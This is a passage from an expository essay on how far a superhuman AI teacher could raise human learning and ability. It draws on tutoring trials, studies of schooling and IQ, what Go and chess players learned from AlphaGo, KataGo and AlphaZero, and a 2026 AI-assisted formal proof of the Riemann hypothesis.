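A trial in five British schools shows that an impressive result can shrink quickly when the question changes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it, and approved about three-quarters of them with almost no changes.

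When pupils tried the same question again, 65% of those with a hint got it right, compared with 91% of those with a human tutor and 93% of those with LearnLM, an AI tutor. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 56%, 61% and 66%, so the advantage of a human tutor over a hint fell from 26 percentage points to less than 5. LearnLM's pupils did 5.5 points better on that question than the human tutors' pupils, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so it is too early to say that the AI taught better.

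At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-run physics class. Each student had one lesson in class and another with the AI. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students learned about twice as much from the AI, judging by a test right after the lesson. According to the website Live in the Future, the effect was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the 194 students finished the AI lesson in 49 minutes instead of 60.

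The setting was unusually favourable. The students were capable and used to studying. The instructors had built the tutor around the exact goals and problems of those lessons, as Potkalitsky points out, and had put step-by-step solutions into its instructions (Burns, 2026, *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*). Students were tested immediately, so the study didn't measure how much they would remember by the end of the year. Still, the tutor was compared with good teaching, so the result suggests that even good lessons can be improved.

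### What a superhuman tutor could improve

The most obvious improvement would be to offer tutoring as good as the Digital Tutor's in every subject. That project needed 24 carefully chosen experts and a lot of money to cover one job. A superintelligence would already know the subject and how to teach it, and could write a course for each pupil. Even if it never taught better than those 24 people, most learners would have a far better teacher than they have now.

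A superintelligence could also get people to do more work. The British tutors' most common reason for changing LearnLM's messages was that it kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. A machine with superhuman social skills would notice this sooner, and would know when to push, change the subject or stop. "Students usually don't know what they don't know," Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report, and such a machine wouldn't have to wait for them to ask for help.

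A superintelligence might also explain things with examples that no human teacher has thought of, and it could remember every mistake a pupil had made. We can't tell from these trials how much that would add, because they all used methods that people already understood. Most of the learners were beginners or schoolchildren, so the results are also weak evidence of what better teaching could do for a leading physicist.

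Some parts of learning would stay slow. A pupil has to practise recalling things herself, and a tutor that simply supplies the answers can leave her worse at working alone. Reviews need to be spaced days or weeks apart. Becoming fluent in a skill takes practice, as D.D. found even with S.F.'s ready-made system for remembering digits. A superintelligence's pupils would also still face the limits on how fast people take in and store information.

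How much this matters depends on how the learner's time divides up. Suppose that a skill takes 1,000 hours to learn from a good human teacher, and that 600 of those hours are practice the pupil would need however good the lessons were. Even a perfect tutor could save only the other 400 hours:

1,000 / 600 ≈ 1.7 times as fast

To make learning ten times as fast, the tutor would have to cut the total to 100 hours, including all practice. We don't know the real split for most subjects. Fletcher and Morrison report that letting people skip what they already know can save up to a third of their time, and the Digital Tutor took less than half as long as the classroom course. Both results are well short of a tenfold speed-up, though neither came from a superhuman teacher.

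The Navy recruits' new skill was also largely limited to what their tutor had taught well. The Navy recalled the main security expert soon after the human-taught course began, so the developers had no good security tutoring to copy, and the recruits learned much of the subject from lectures. In the final exercise, they did no better on security than the classroom group, and the experienced sailors beat both. The evidence is weak because each group had only four teams, but it suggests that learning to find faults in a network hadn't made the recruits much better at protecting one.

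## Whether teaching can raise general ability

If the Digital Tutor had raised the recruits' general ability, they would probably have done better at security too, despite the poor lessons. The best evidence that teaching can raise general ability comes from ordinary schools.

### What an extra year of school does to IQ scores

People with more education get higher IQ scores, but this is partly because pupils with higher scores stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, in which researchers had tried to separate the two causes. The researchers had used three kinds of comparison:

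| Who they compared | IQ points per extra year | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |
| People born before and after a law that lengthened schooling | 2.1 | 48 |
| People with similar childhood scores who went on to get different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |

Nearly half of the tests in the studies behind the 5.2-point gain covered things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on these tests and 3.8 on the others. It also may not last, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed the children into adulthood.

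The gains from longer compulsory schooling seem to last, since they were about as large in people of 70 as in people of 18. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, similarly conclude that people keep the benefits of education into old age, although their abilities then decline about as fast as everyone else's.

Norway provides one of the clearest cases. Between 1955 and 1972 it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and each municipality made the change in its own year. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, could therefore compare places that had just changed with places that hadn't. They had scores for 107,000 men, who had taken the army's intelligence test at about 19. The reform raised the average score by 0.603 points and average schooling by only 0.163 years, because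 many boys would have stayed on anyway. If the extra schooling caused the whole rise, a full year was worth

0.603 / 0.163 ≈ 3.7 points

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave between 2.4 and 4.7 points. When Brinch and Galloway repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened two years earlier or later, they found no significant effect, as we would expect if the reform was the cause. But the reform also brought a more academic curriculum to many pupils, so better lessons may account for part of the 3.7 points. That would make the effect of an extra year of school harder to estimate, but it would also suggest that better teaching can raise IQ.

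*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11, using the gap between a child's age and school year to separate the effects of schooling from those of growing up. A year of school raised crystallised intelligence by 0.22 SD (about 3 IQ points), and fluid intelligence and working memory by 0.14 SD each (about 2 points). The working memory result rests on a single task, on which a year of school improved scores twice as much as a year of getting older. Schooling had about the same effect whatever a child's family background or genes, so it raised scores without noticeably narrowing the gaps between children.

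Genetic evidence gives a similar figure. Children inherit a largely random selection of their parents' gene variants, so researchers can use variants linked to longer schooling to estimate how schooling affects intelligence. Anderson, Howe and colleagues used this method in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* (2020) and found that education and intelligence each raise the other. After they dropped the 125 of their 148 education variants that seemed to affect intelligence first, they estimated that 3.6 more years of schooling raised intelligence by 0.57 SD, or about 2.4 IQ points per year. The method goes wrong if the remaining variants affect intelligence other than through schooling.

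### Smaller gains from university

An adult who learns from a superintelligence will usually have finished school, so the effect of higher education is more relevant to them. No law requires people to go to university, so researchers usually compare adults with different amounts of education who had similar scores as children. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this comparison exaggerates the effect.

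Suppose two girls both score 110 at age ten, and only one goes to university. Test scores are partly luck, and children develop at different rates, so the girl who got into university was probably abler by 18. She would probably have scored higher as an adult even if she hadn't gone. The usual method counts that difference as an effect of university.

Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in data on 6,766 British people born in 1970. The correction lowered the estimated gain from about 0.9 IQ points per year of higher education to 0.4, and the first two years seemed to add more than later ones. The adult test had only 23 questions, all about numbers, so it was a narrow measure of intelligence.

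Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi (2026), in *Schooling and adult cognitive skills*, are more optimistic. Using education reforms in 21 European countries, they estimate that an extra year of education raises adults' numeracy and literacy by 0.2 to 0.25 SD, and that graduating from college raises them about twice as much as an average extra year. Even spread over a four-year degree, the college gain would be at least 1.5 points a year on the IQ scale, several times Eriksson's figure. Part of the gap may come from work, since Cappellari and colleagues think graduates keep improving because they get jobs that use and develop their skills. Their estimates also assume that the reforms affected skills mainly by adding years of education rather than by making schools better.

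No one knows how far such gains add up. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no rigorous study of the question, and they expect each further year to add less. A gain of 7 SD, or 105 points, would take about 28 years of extra schooling at 3.7 points a year, and more than 260 years at 0.4 points a year.

### Testing whether g rose

A higher IQ score can come from greater general ability (*g*) or from improvement in several separate skills that the test measures. Charles Spearman, who discovered *g*, guessed in 1927 that education mostly improves specific abilities and has little if any effect on *g*. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't check this because nearly all the studies they analyzed reported scores on individual tests.

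Researchers can check whether schooling raises *g*, because *g* affects some tests more than others. Suppose people who are 1 SD higher in *g* score 0.8 SD higher on abstract puzzles but only 0.4 SD higher at repeating lists. If schooling raises *g* by half an SD, puzzle scores should rise by 0.4 SD and list scores by 0.2 SD. But if puzzle scores don't change and list scores rise by 0.3 SD, schooling must have improved something specific to lists.

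Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, applied this idea to 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all of them took a set of ten tests at about 70. Ritchie and colleagues compared three models, each of which allowed for the childhood score:

- **Model A:** education raises *g*, which raises all ten scores in proportion.
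- **Model B:** education raises *g* and also improves some tests directly.
- **Model C:** education improves particular tests directly and doesn't affect *g*.

A model with more links can always fit the data at least as well, so they used a measure of fit that penalises extra links. Model C scored best on this measure. It linked education to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to a test of remembering a story. It had no links to the other three, which all measured how much people could hold in mind at once, for example by repeating digits backwards.

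This is some of the best evidence that schooling doesn't affect *g*, but it isn't decisive. All three models fit the data well, and when Ritchie and colleagues adjusted for childhood scores in a different way, Model C fit only slightly better than Model B. Most participants differed by only a year or two of schooling. They also took the second set of tests more than 50 years after leaving school, so a rise in *g* could have faded by then. And the seven tests on which scores improved included abstract puzzles as well as memory and speed, so the "specific skills" include much of what people mean by thinking.

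Judd and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They combined their tests into one *g* score, and schooling raised it by about 0.14 SD. But a combined score will rise if enough of its parts do, so this result doesn't show whether the gains followed the pattern that a rise in *g* would produce.

Researchers also disagree about what schooling does to executive functions, the skills people use to control their attention and behaviour. Petrova (2025), in *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation*, reports an analysis suggesting that school improves them more than growing older does, and compares this to upgrading the brain's "operating system". *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, however, reports large differences, even on simple tasks, between British children and children in Bolivia and the Kunene region of southern Africa, only some of whom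 lived in communities with good schools. Kunene children who went to school scored about 1.2 lower than British children of the same age and sex on a test of how long a list they could repeat. The tasks seem to measure skills that children pick up in a particular culture, not basic features of every human mind. If so, a pupil's scores can improve without any change in her brain's basic capacities.

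Better schools may not help with those capacities either. Ritchie and colleagues cite research in which children at better schools did better in mathematics and English, but no better on tests of processing speed, working memory and reasoning. In earlier work on the same Scots, they also found that people with more education didn't have faster reactions. A superintelligence's teaching would differ from an ordinary school's far more than two ordinary schools differ from each other, so these findings don't rule out a rise in *g*, but they give no sign that *g* rises with the quality of teaching.

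### Rising scores across generations

The rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, is larger than any gain researchers have produced on purpose. Its size has varied a good deal between places. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* reports a rise of about 1.4 points a decade among 11-year-olds. In Norway, Brinch and Galloway found a rise of about 2 points a decade among men born in the 1950s and attributed more than a third of it to the school reform.

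These gains were probably not all in general ability. At the rate of 2.5 points a decade common in the West, the average adult of 1900 would score about 75 by the standards of 2000. Many people with that score today struggle with ordinary schoolwork, and what we know of people in 1900 doesn't suggest that the average adult had such difficulty.

James Flynn, the political scientist after whom the effect is named, thought that people had learned a new way of looking at the world. A child in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A child today says that both are mammals, which is the answer that earns marks on the test. The 1900 child wasn't stupid, but she hadn't learned to sort things into abstract categories.

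According to Ritchie and colleagues, a 2013 review found that scores had risen most on tests that depend less on *g*, which supports Flynn's account. Better food and health probably contributed too, so we can't credit the whole rise to teaching. Even so, a habit of abstract thought is useful in science, law and many other fields.

### Brain training

Brain-training programs try to raise general ability by making people practise tasks that seem to depend on it. In one popular task, the dual n-back, a person watches a square move around a grid while hearing a series of letters. She presses a key whenever the position or letter matches the one from, say, three steps earlier. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that a few weeks of this practice raised people's scores on tests of fluid intelligence. Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) ran a more careful trial, in which one comparison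 group practised a different task, and found no gain in fluid intelligence.

In the largest trial, run by Adrian Owen and colleagues in 2010, 11,430 people practised tasks on a website for six weeks. They got better at those tasks but not at others, even closely related ones. According to reviews described by Ritchie and colleagues, working memory training improves working memory and closely related tasks but doesn't seem to help with reasoning or arithmetic, though one review of older adults was more positive. Similarly, S.F. learned to repeat 79 digits but got no better at repeating consonants.

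These programs are a weak test of what a superintelligence could do. Owen's participants could complete the course with about three hours of practice, while a school year contains around a thousand hours of lessons. The programs also usually repeat a few simple tasks and teach nothing useful elsewhere. Their results do show that a mental capacity, unlike a muscle, does not become stronger in general just from being exercised.

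### The case that the brain is the limit

Some people want to create humans who are 7 standard deviations (SD) above average at solving problems, in the hope that these people could work out how to build superintelligence safely. On a bell curve, only about one person in 800 billion is that far above average, so probably no one ever has been. Some of those pursuing this put most of their hope in genetic engineering and dismiss brain training, mnemonic systems and similar techniques as far too weak. They estimate that today's genetic data would allow a gain of a little over 3 SD, or about 50 IQ points, which is far more than any form of teaching has achieved.

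They agree that good methods of thinking help, but they believe these methods are hard to teach because no one can see or properly understand how another person thinks. Programmers can copy a good program, find its faults and repair it, but we can't do that with the habits of a great physicist. Methods that work for one person also often depend on circumstances that others don't share.

This is a good explanation of why people have struggled to improve each other's thinking, but it is less persuasive about a superintelligence. Such a machine could follow a pupil's reasoning through thousands of problems and notice where she goes wrong. It might understand her habits of thought much better than she does.

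An argument from evolution would be harder for a superintelligence to get around. It takes its name from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but only for a time. The Algernon argument goes like this:

1. Cleverer people had more surviving children, at least for much of our past.
2. A simple genetic change that made people cleverer at no cost would therefore have spread to everyone.
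3. So any simple change that still isn't universal probably has a cost, or makes no real difference.

The human brain, for example, is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so a bigger one would have meant finding more food.

Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), describe the main reasons this argument can fail. Conditions have changed since we evolved, so some old drawbacks no longer matter much. For example, most people in rich countries could easily afford the extra food for a brain that used more energy. Evolution also favoured traits that led to more descendants, which are not always the traits that help people prove theorems. And evolution could not produce some improvements, because it proceeds only by small steps that are each useful at the time.

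The argument is strongest against tricks that would switch the brain into a better state. If a flickering light could permanently improve people's reasoning with no drawbacks, the brain must already be capable of that better state, and evolution could probably have made it the default. The narrow effect of flicker at a person's alpha rhythm is therefore unsurprising.

### What culture added

Evolution had much less chance to supply good ideas. Genes can give a child the ability to learn a language, but they can't encode a method like long division. Human biology has hardly changed in 40,000 years, so apart from any effects of better food and health, everything that separates a modern engineer's thinking from that of people back then had to reach her through her senses.

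So the Algernon argument puts no clear limit on what ideas can do. A defender could reply that billions of people have had good reasons to look for better ways to think over thousands of years, and may already have found every method that is both easy to learn and widely useful.

This search seems to have been very inefficient, since useful methods have gone undiscovered for a very long time even when brilliant people needed them. People had gambled with dice for thousands of years before Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the basic mathematics of probability in 1654, though much of it is simple enough for a teenager to learn. Archimedes, one of the greatest mathematicians of antiquity, had no good way to write large numbers and had to invent a special system for naming them.

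The search has become more thorough since then. Millions of people now do research for a living, and they can read each other's work within hours of its publication. A method as simple and useful as decimal numerals would be harder to miss today.

### Methods of thinking

In the numerals we use today, a digit's value depends on its position, so the 4 in 47 means forty. To multiply 47 by 36, a pupil needs four products from the times table:

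- 7 × 6 = 42 and 40 × 6 = 240, which make 282
- 7 × 30 = 210 and 40 × 30 = 1,200, which make 1,410

She adds 282 and 1,410 to get 1,692.

The simplest way to multiply 47 by 36 in Roman numerals is to multiply each symbol in one number by each symbol in the other. The easiest way to write 47 here is XXXXVII, which has seven symbols. XXXVI has five, so there are 7 × 5 = 35 products. Each product is easy to work out. For example, X times X is C, and X times V is L. Together they give twelve Cs, seven Ls, twelve Xs, four Vs and two Is. The pupil then trades small symbols for larger ones, such as two Vs for an X or five Xs for an L, until she reaches MDCLXXXXII, or 1,692.

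A modern pupil therefore does about a ninth as many multiplications. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because she first has to memorise the times table, whereas the Roman method needs only a few simple rules. Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth (2008) modelled both systems and found that Roman numerals required less memory but many more steps on paper. Romans also had counting boards, so they didn't have to calculate with written numerals.

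Algebraic notation also saves mental work. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote his equations in words. In one of them, the square of an unknown number plus ten times the number equals 39. To solve it, he halved the ten to get 5, squared that to get 25, added 39 to get 64, took the square root to get 8, and subtracted 5 to get the answer, 3. He needed separate methods for six types of equation, partly because he didn't use negative numbers. A modern pupil writes all six as ax² + bx + c = 0 and learns one formula. She can also rearrange the symbols without thinking about what each one stands for, which leaves more of her working memory for the rest of the problem.

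Children who learn mental abacus first calculate on a real abacus, where each column of beads stands for a digit, and then by moving imaginary beads. Experts can add long lists of numbers remarkably fast. Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) found that users seem to store each column as a unit and can hold only about three or four columns clearly. Users still have ordinary working memory, but the method makes good use of it.

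Barner and colleagues (2016) then tested the method with 204 primary-school children in India. Over three years, randomly chosen children learned the mental abacus while others had extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities didn't improve. Children who started with better spatial working memory gained more from the method.

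Probability training applies more widely, to almost any subject. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a contest to predict world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team gave randomly chosen volunteers a course in reasoning about probability that took less than an hour. Among other things, it taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before. To predict whether a government would fall within a year, for example, they would first ask how many governments like it usually fall in that time. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that over the following year, the forecasts of people who took the course were 6 to 11% more accurate than those of people who hadn't.

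That gain is small, but the course took very little time, and the gain carried over to questions written after the course. Brain training has rarely produced a similar result, even with far more time, probably because it doesn't teach people anything they can use on a new problem.

### How much better the undiscovered methods could be

Small gains could add up to a large one. If a superintelligence found 20 methods that each made someone 5% more productive, and their effects multiplied, she would be

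1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as productive

In practice, the methods would overlap, and many would help only with certain kinds of work. Logarithms, which John Napier published in 1614, turned multiplication into addition. Pierre-Simon Laplace said that they doubled the life of astronomers by shortening their labours. They greatly helped people who spent much of their time on long calculations, but didn't help people whose work involved little calculation, such as lawyers.

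Some of the gain wouldn't require any discoveries. Most adults have never had even an hour of training in probability, and many never learned to use algebra easily. A superintelligence could start by teaching people the best methods we already have, which would help beginners a good deal. Leading scientists already know most of the methods in their own fields, so they would depend more on new ones.

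We can't measure methods that no one has found, but we could better guess how good they are if we knew how much results differ among people with equal IQ scores and similar training. If the best of them used habits that the others could learn, there would still be a lot to gain from better methods. There would be less to gain if the differences in results mostly followed differences in working memory and speed.

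Someone could also list the methods that have spread across several fields, such as graphs, algebra, controlled experiments and computer programming, and check whether new ones have become rarer as the number of researchers has grown. A falling rate would suggest that the easily found ones are running out. But it would be evidence only about the methods that people can find, and a superintelligence might find others.

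The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a machine designs a new notation or way of reasoning for some part of mathematics, and researchers randomly assign students to learn either that or the usual one. Both groups would attempt the same new problems without the machine, including some from another field. If the new method helped in both fields, that would be strong evidence that people have missed important ways of thinking. A failure would be much weaker evidence that they haven't, because the researchers might have picked a subject whose notation was already very good.

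## What people have learned from machines better than themselves

No one has tested whether a superintelligence could improve human thinking by communication alone, but something close to that test happened by accident in the board game Go. Professionals had studied Go full time for generations, and by 2015 they had good reason to think they knew most of its best opening moves. After programs overtook them, the professionals found that they had been wrong about this.

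### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee had expected to win all five. In February 2017 an update made Leela the first publicly available program to play better than the best professionals.

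Programs like Leela are limited as teaching tools. For any position, they show a few good moves, the chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to follow, but they don't show why those moves are good. Players aren't allowed to use them in professional matches, so better play in those matches means the players have become better without help.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. In each position, KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. A move's score was 100 minus the difference. If KataGo's choice gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's gave 49%, the player's move scored 97.

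The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence of play different from every earlier game in the database. This move should come later as the database grows, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier.

The gap in quality between new moves and other moves also shrank. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

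Players might have achieved all this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues checked this in five ways:

- They dropped the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence no one had played before, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
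- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, which would take the game off a memorised line. Those replies improved too.
- They dropped the new moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining new moves still came earlier than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. Any sequence that players had copied from those games would no longer count as new, but the trend hardly changed.

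Memorisation is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the players may not have understood why the new moves were good. Someone could pick up a habit from a program, such as invading a corner early, and use it well in unfamiliar positions without being able to explain why it works. That would be a gain in skill, though a narrower one than understanding.

### How much the players gained

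Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the years around Leela's release. They graded 749,190 moves from 24,973 professional games between 2015 and 2019, concentrating on the first 30 moves of each game. Before the release, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or 31%. Each player makes 15 of those 30 moves, so against an opponent who hadn't improved, the gain would add up to roughly

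15 × 0.756 ≈ 11 percentage points

Most opponents improved as well. The number of serious errors, meaning moves that cut the chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more, fell by 34%.

Every professional could use the programs, so Choi and colleagues had no proper control group. They compared players who had probably used the programs more with those who had probably used them less. Professionals under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had followed the same trend before the release. The younger players' share of wins against older ones rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where interest in the programs was lower.

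The professionals' moves didn't improve after the release in 2015 of an older program, Crazy Stone, which was much weaker than they were. This suggests that extra practice against a computer wasn't enough, and that they needed a better player to learn from.

The benefit was largest in the opening. Younger players' extra gain was 0.20 points a move over the first 30 moves and 0.05 over the first 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that players have more to learn early on, when there are so many possible moves that they have to rely on custom. Openings are also easier to study at home because similar positions keep coming up.

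A second paper by Choi, Kang and colleagues, *The dual edges of AI* (2025), examined the standard patterns that players use in the corners of the board, some of which are centuries old. The pattern that became most popular after Leela's release had hardly ever appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7% of all those played. The four most common patterns together rose from about 8–13% of the total to as much as 37%. Players were abandoning old sequences, as Shin's team found, but many were switching to the same few new ones.

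The strongest professionals switched the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 67% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so a player needs a lot of expertise to work out what to do next. If they are right, a teacher that could explain the moves would help weaker players more than these programs did.

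### Harder positions

Professional games have also become more complicated. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the different fights on a board depend on each other. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of the board, then repeatedly added a stone at a random point and recorded how the predictions changed. They drew a strong link between two areas if the predictions for them tended to change together, especially if the areas were close. They then calculated a number from the network of links, which is high when one move can affect many areas at once.

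In professional games, this number was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved at once, as the best programs do.

The paper's title gives AI more credit than the dates support, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around when the rise began, but these were far weaker than professionals. Some other change in how people played may have started the rise, and AlphaGo may have added to it later.

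Professionals still make more errors as fights build up, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suspect that limited working memory makes people settle fights sooner than programs do. That fits what psychologists know about working memory, but nobody has tested it on these players.

Go is strong evidence that experts can be stuck for decades without having reached the limits of their brains. The professionals of 2015 had the same brains as those of 2019 and nearly the same knowledge of the game's history, but they were missing ideas they could learn within a couple of years. Learning from superhuman programs eliminated only about a third of their losses in the opening, though, and even the best professionals still have no chance against the programs.

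### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess players have learned from computers for longer. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that early chess computers helped people improve by substituting for scarce human training partners. According to Choi and colleagues, only players weaker than the computers benefited.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that people didn't have. They then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

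AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers, which gives every position a score. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had rejected. Suppose there were only three numbers, and the chosen line leads to 5, 2 and 7 while a rejected line leads to 5, 4 and 3. The first number can't explain the choice, because it is the same in both. A weight of 1 on the third number and 0 on the others gives the chosen line a score of 7 and the rejected one a score of 3, so the third number may represent the reason for the choice. The second number might also explain it, so they made many comparisons at different points in the line and looked for the smallest weights that fitted them all.

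They then filtered the concepts in two steps:

1. **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the stronger version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned more from them than from random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
2. **Is it new?** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

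Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

Four of the world's best players took part in the test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each one solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores, which Schut and colleagues published as percentages without names, correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

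| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's answers and 24 of 52 afterwards. Luck alone would rarely produce a rise that large, but the study had no control group of grandmasters who saw unrelated puzzles between the two tests. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have noticed that AlphaZero's answers tended to be surprising, and looked for surprising moves without learning any particular concept.

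The details of the grandmasters' play make it more believable that they learned something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first moved a bishop to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then moved it to its final square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, which let White sacrifice a queen later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing it. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

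The lesson failed to convey another concept, which was to gain space for one's pieces instead of winning back a lost pawn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a later puzzle rejected the right move because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra pawn. AlphaZero's analysis went further and showed that the rook would be badly placed.

The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters had learned the idea but still trusted more familiar strategies.

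The teaching was very basic. The grandmasters had limited time and saw only a few examples with AlphaZero's calculations. They got no explanation in words and couldn't ask what would happen after a different move. A superintelligence could teach much better in all of these ways. But no one measured whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts a month later or won more games.

### A proof in 17 million lines

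Mathematicians had far less success learning from machines in the autumn of 2026, although the machines' results were much more impressive. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

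He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with no paper to explain it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the communities behind Lean and its main library confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. Several independently written checkers accepted it. So mathematicians can be certain that the hypothesis is true without knowing why, much as the colour-blind woman could be certain that her friend's two balls differed.

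If someone read one line every two seconds, the whole proof would take

17,000,000 × 2 / 3,600 ≈ 9,400 hours

or 4.7 working years of 2,000 hours. Two seconds is enough to read a line but usually not enough to see why it follows from the others, so understanding the proof this way would take far longer.

Alpöge originally said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that a joke, gave the true length as 60,000 pages, and bet that most of it was unnecessary. The shortest readable proof may therefore be much shorter. Reading 60,000 pages at ten pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, would take about 24 working years.

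Alpöge presumably understands more of the argument than anyone else. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he began with an easier setting, steered Claude towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and got a vital suggestion from Claude at a late stage. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The number theorist Kevin Buzzard was blunter about everyone else's understanding, saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

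People contributed even less to the mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that it contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the number of manuscripts at 722. A person can obtain a result this way without learning any mathematics.

### Whether mathematics is about theorems

Some people think results like these miss the point of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that people should be able to understand a proof and share it. Traditionally, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and they could then pass those ideas on. Readers also didn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, since in principle they could check the proof themselves.

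Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the Riemann proof too, but they have to trust the software. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians have long treated a fully formal proof as the ideal, because it makes every step explicit. They think the large number of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

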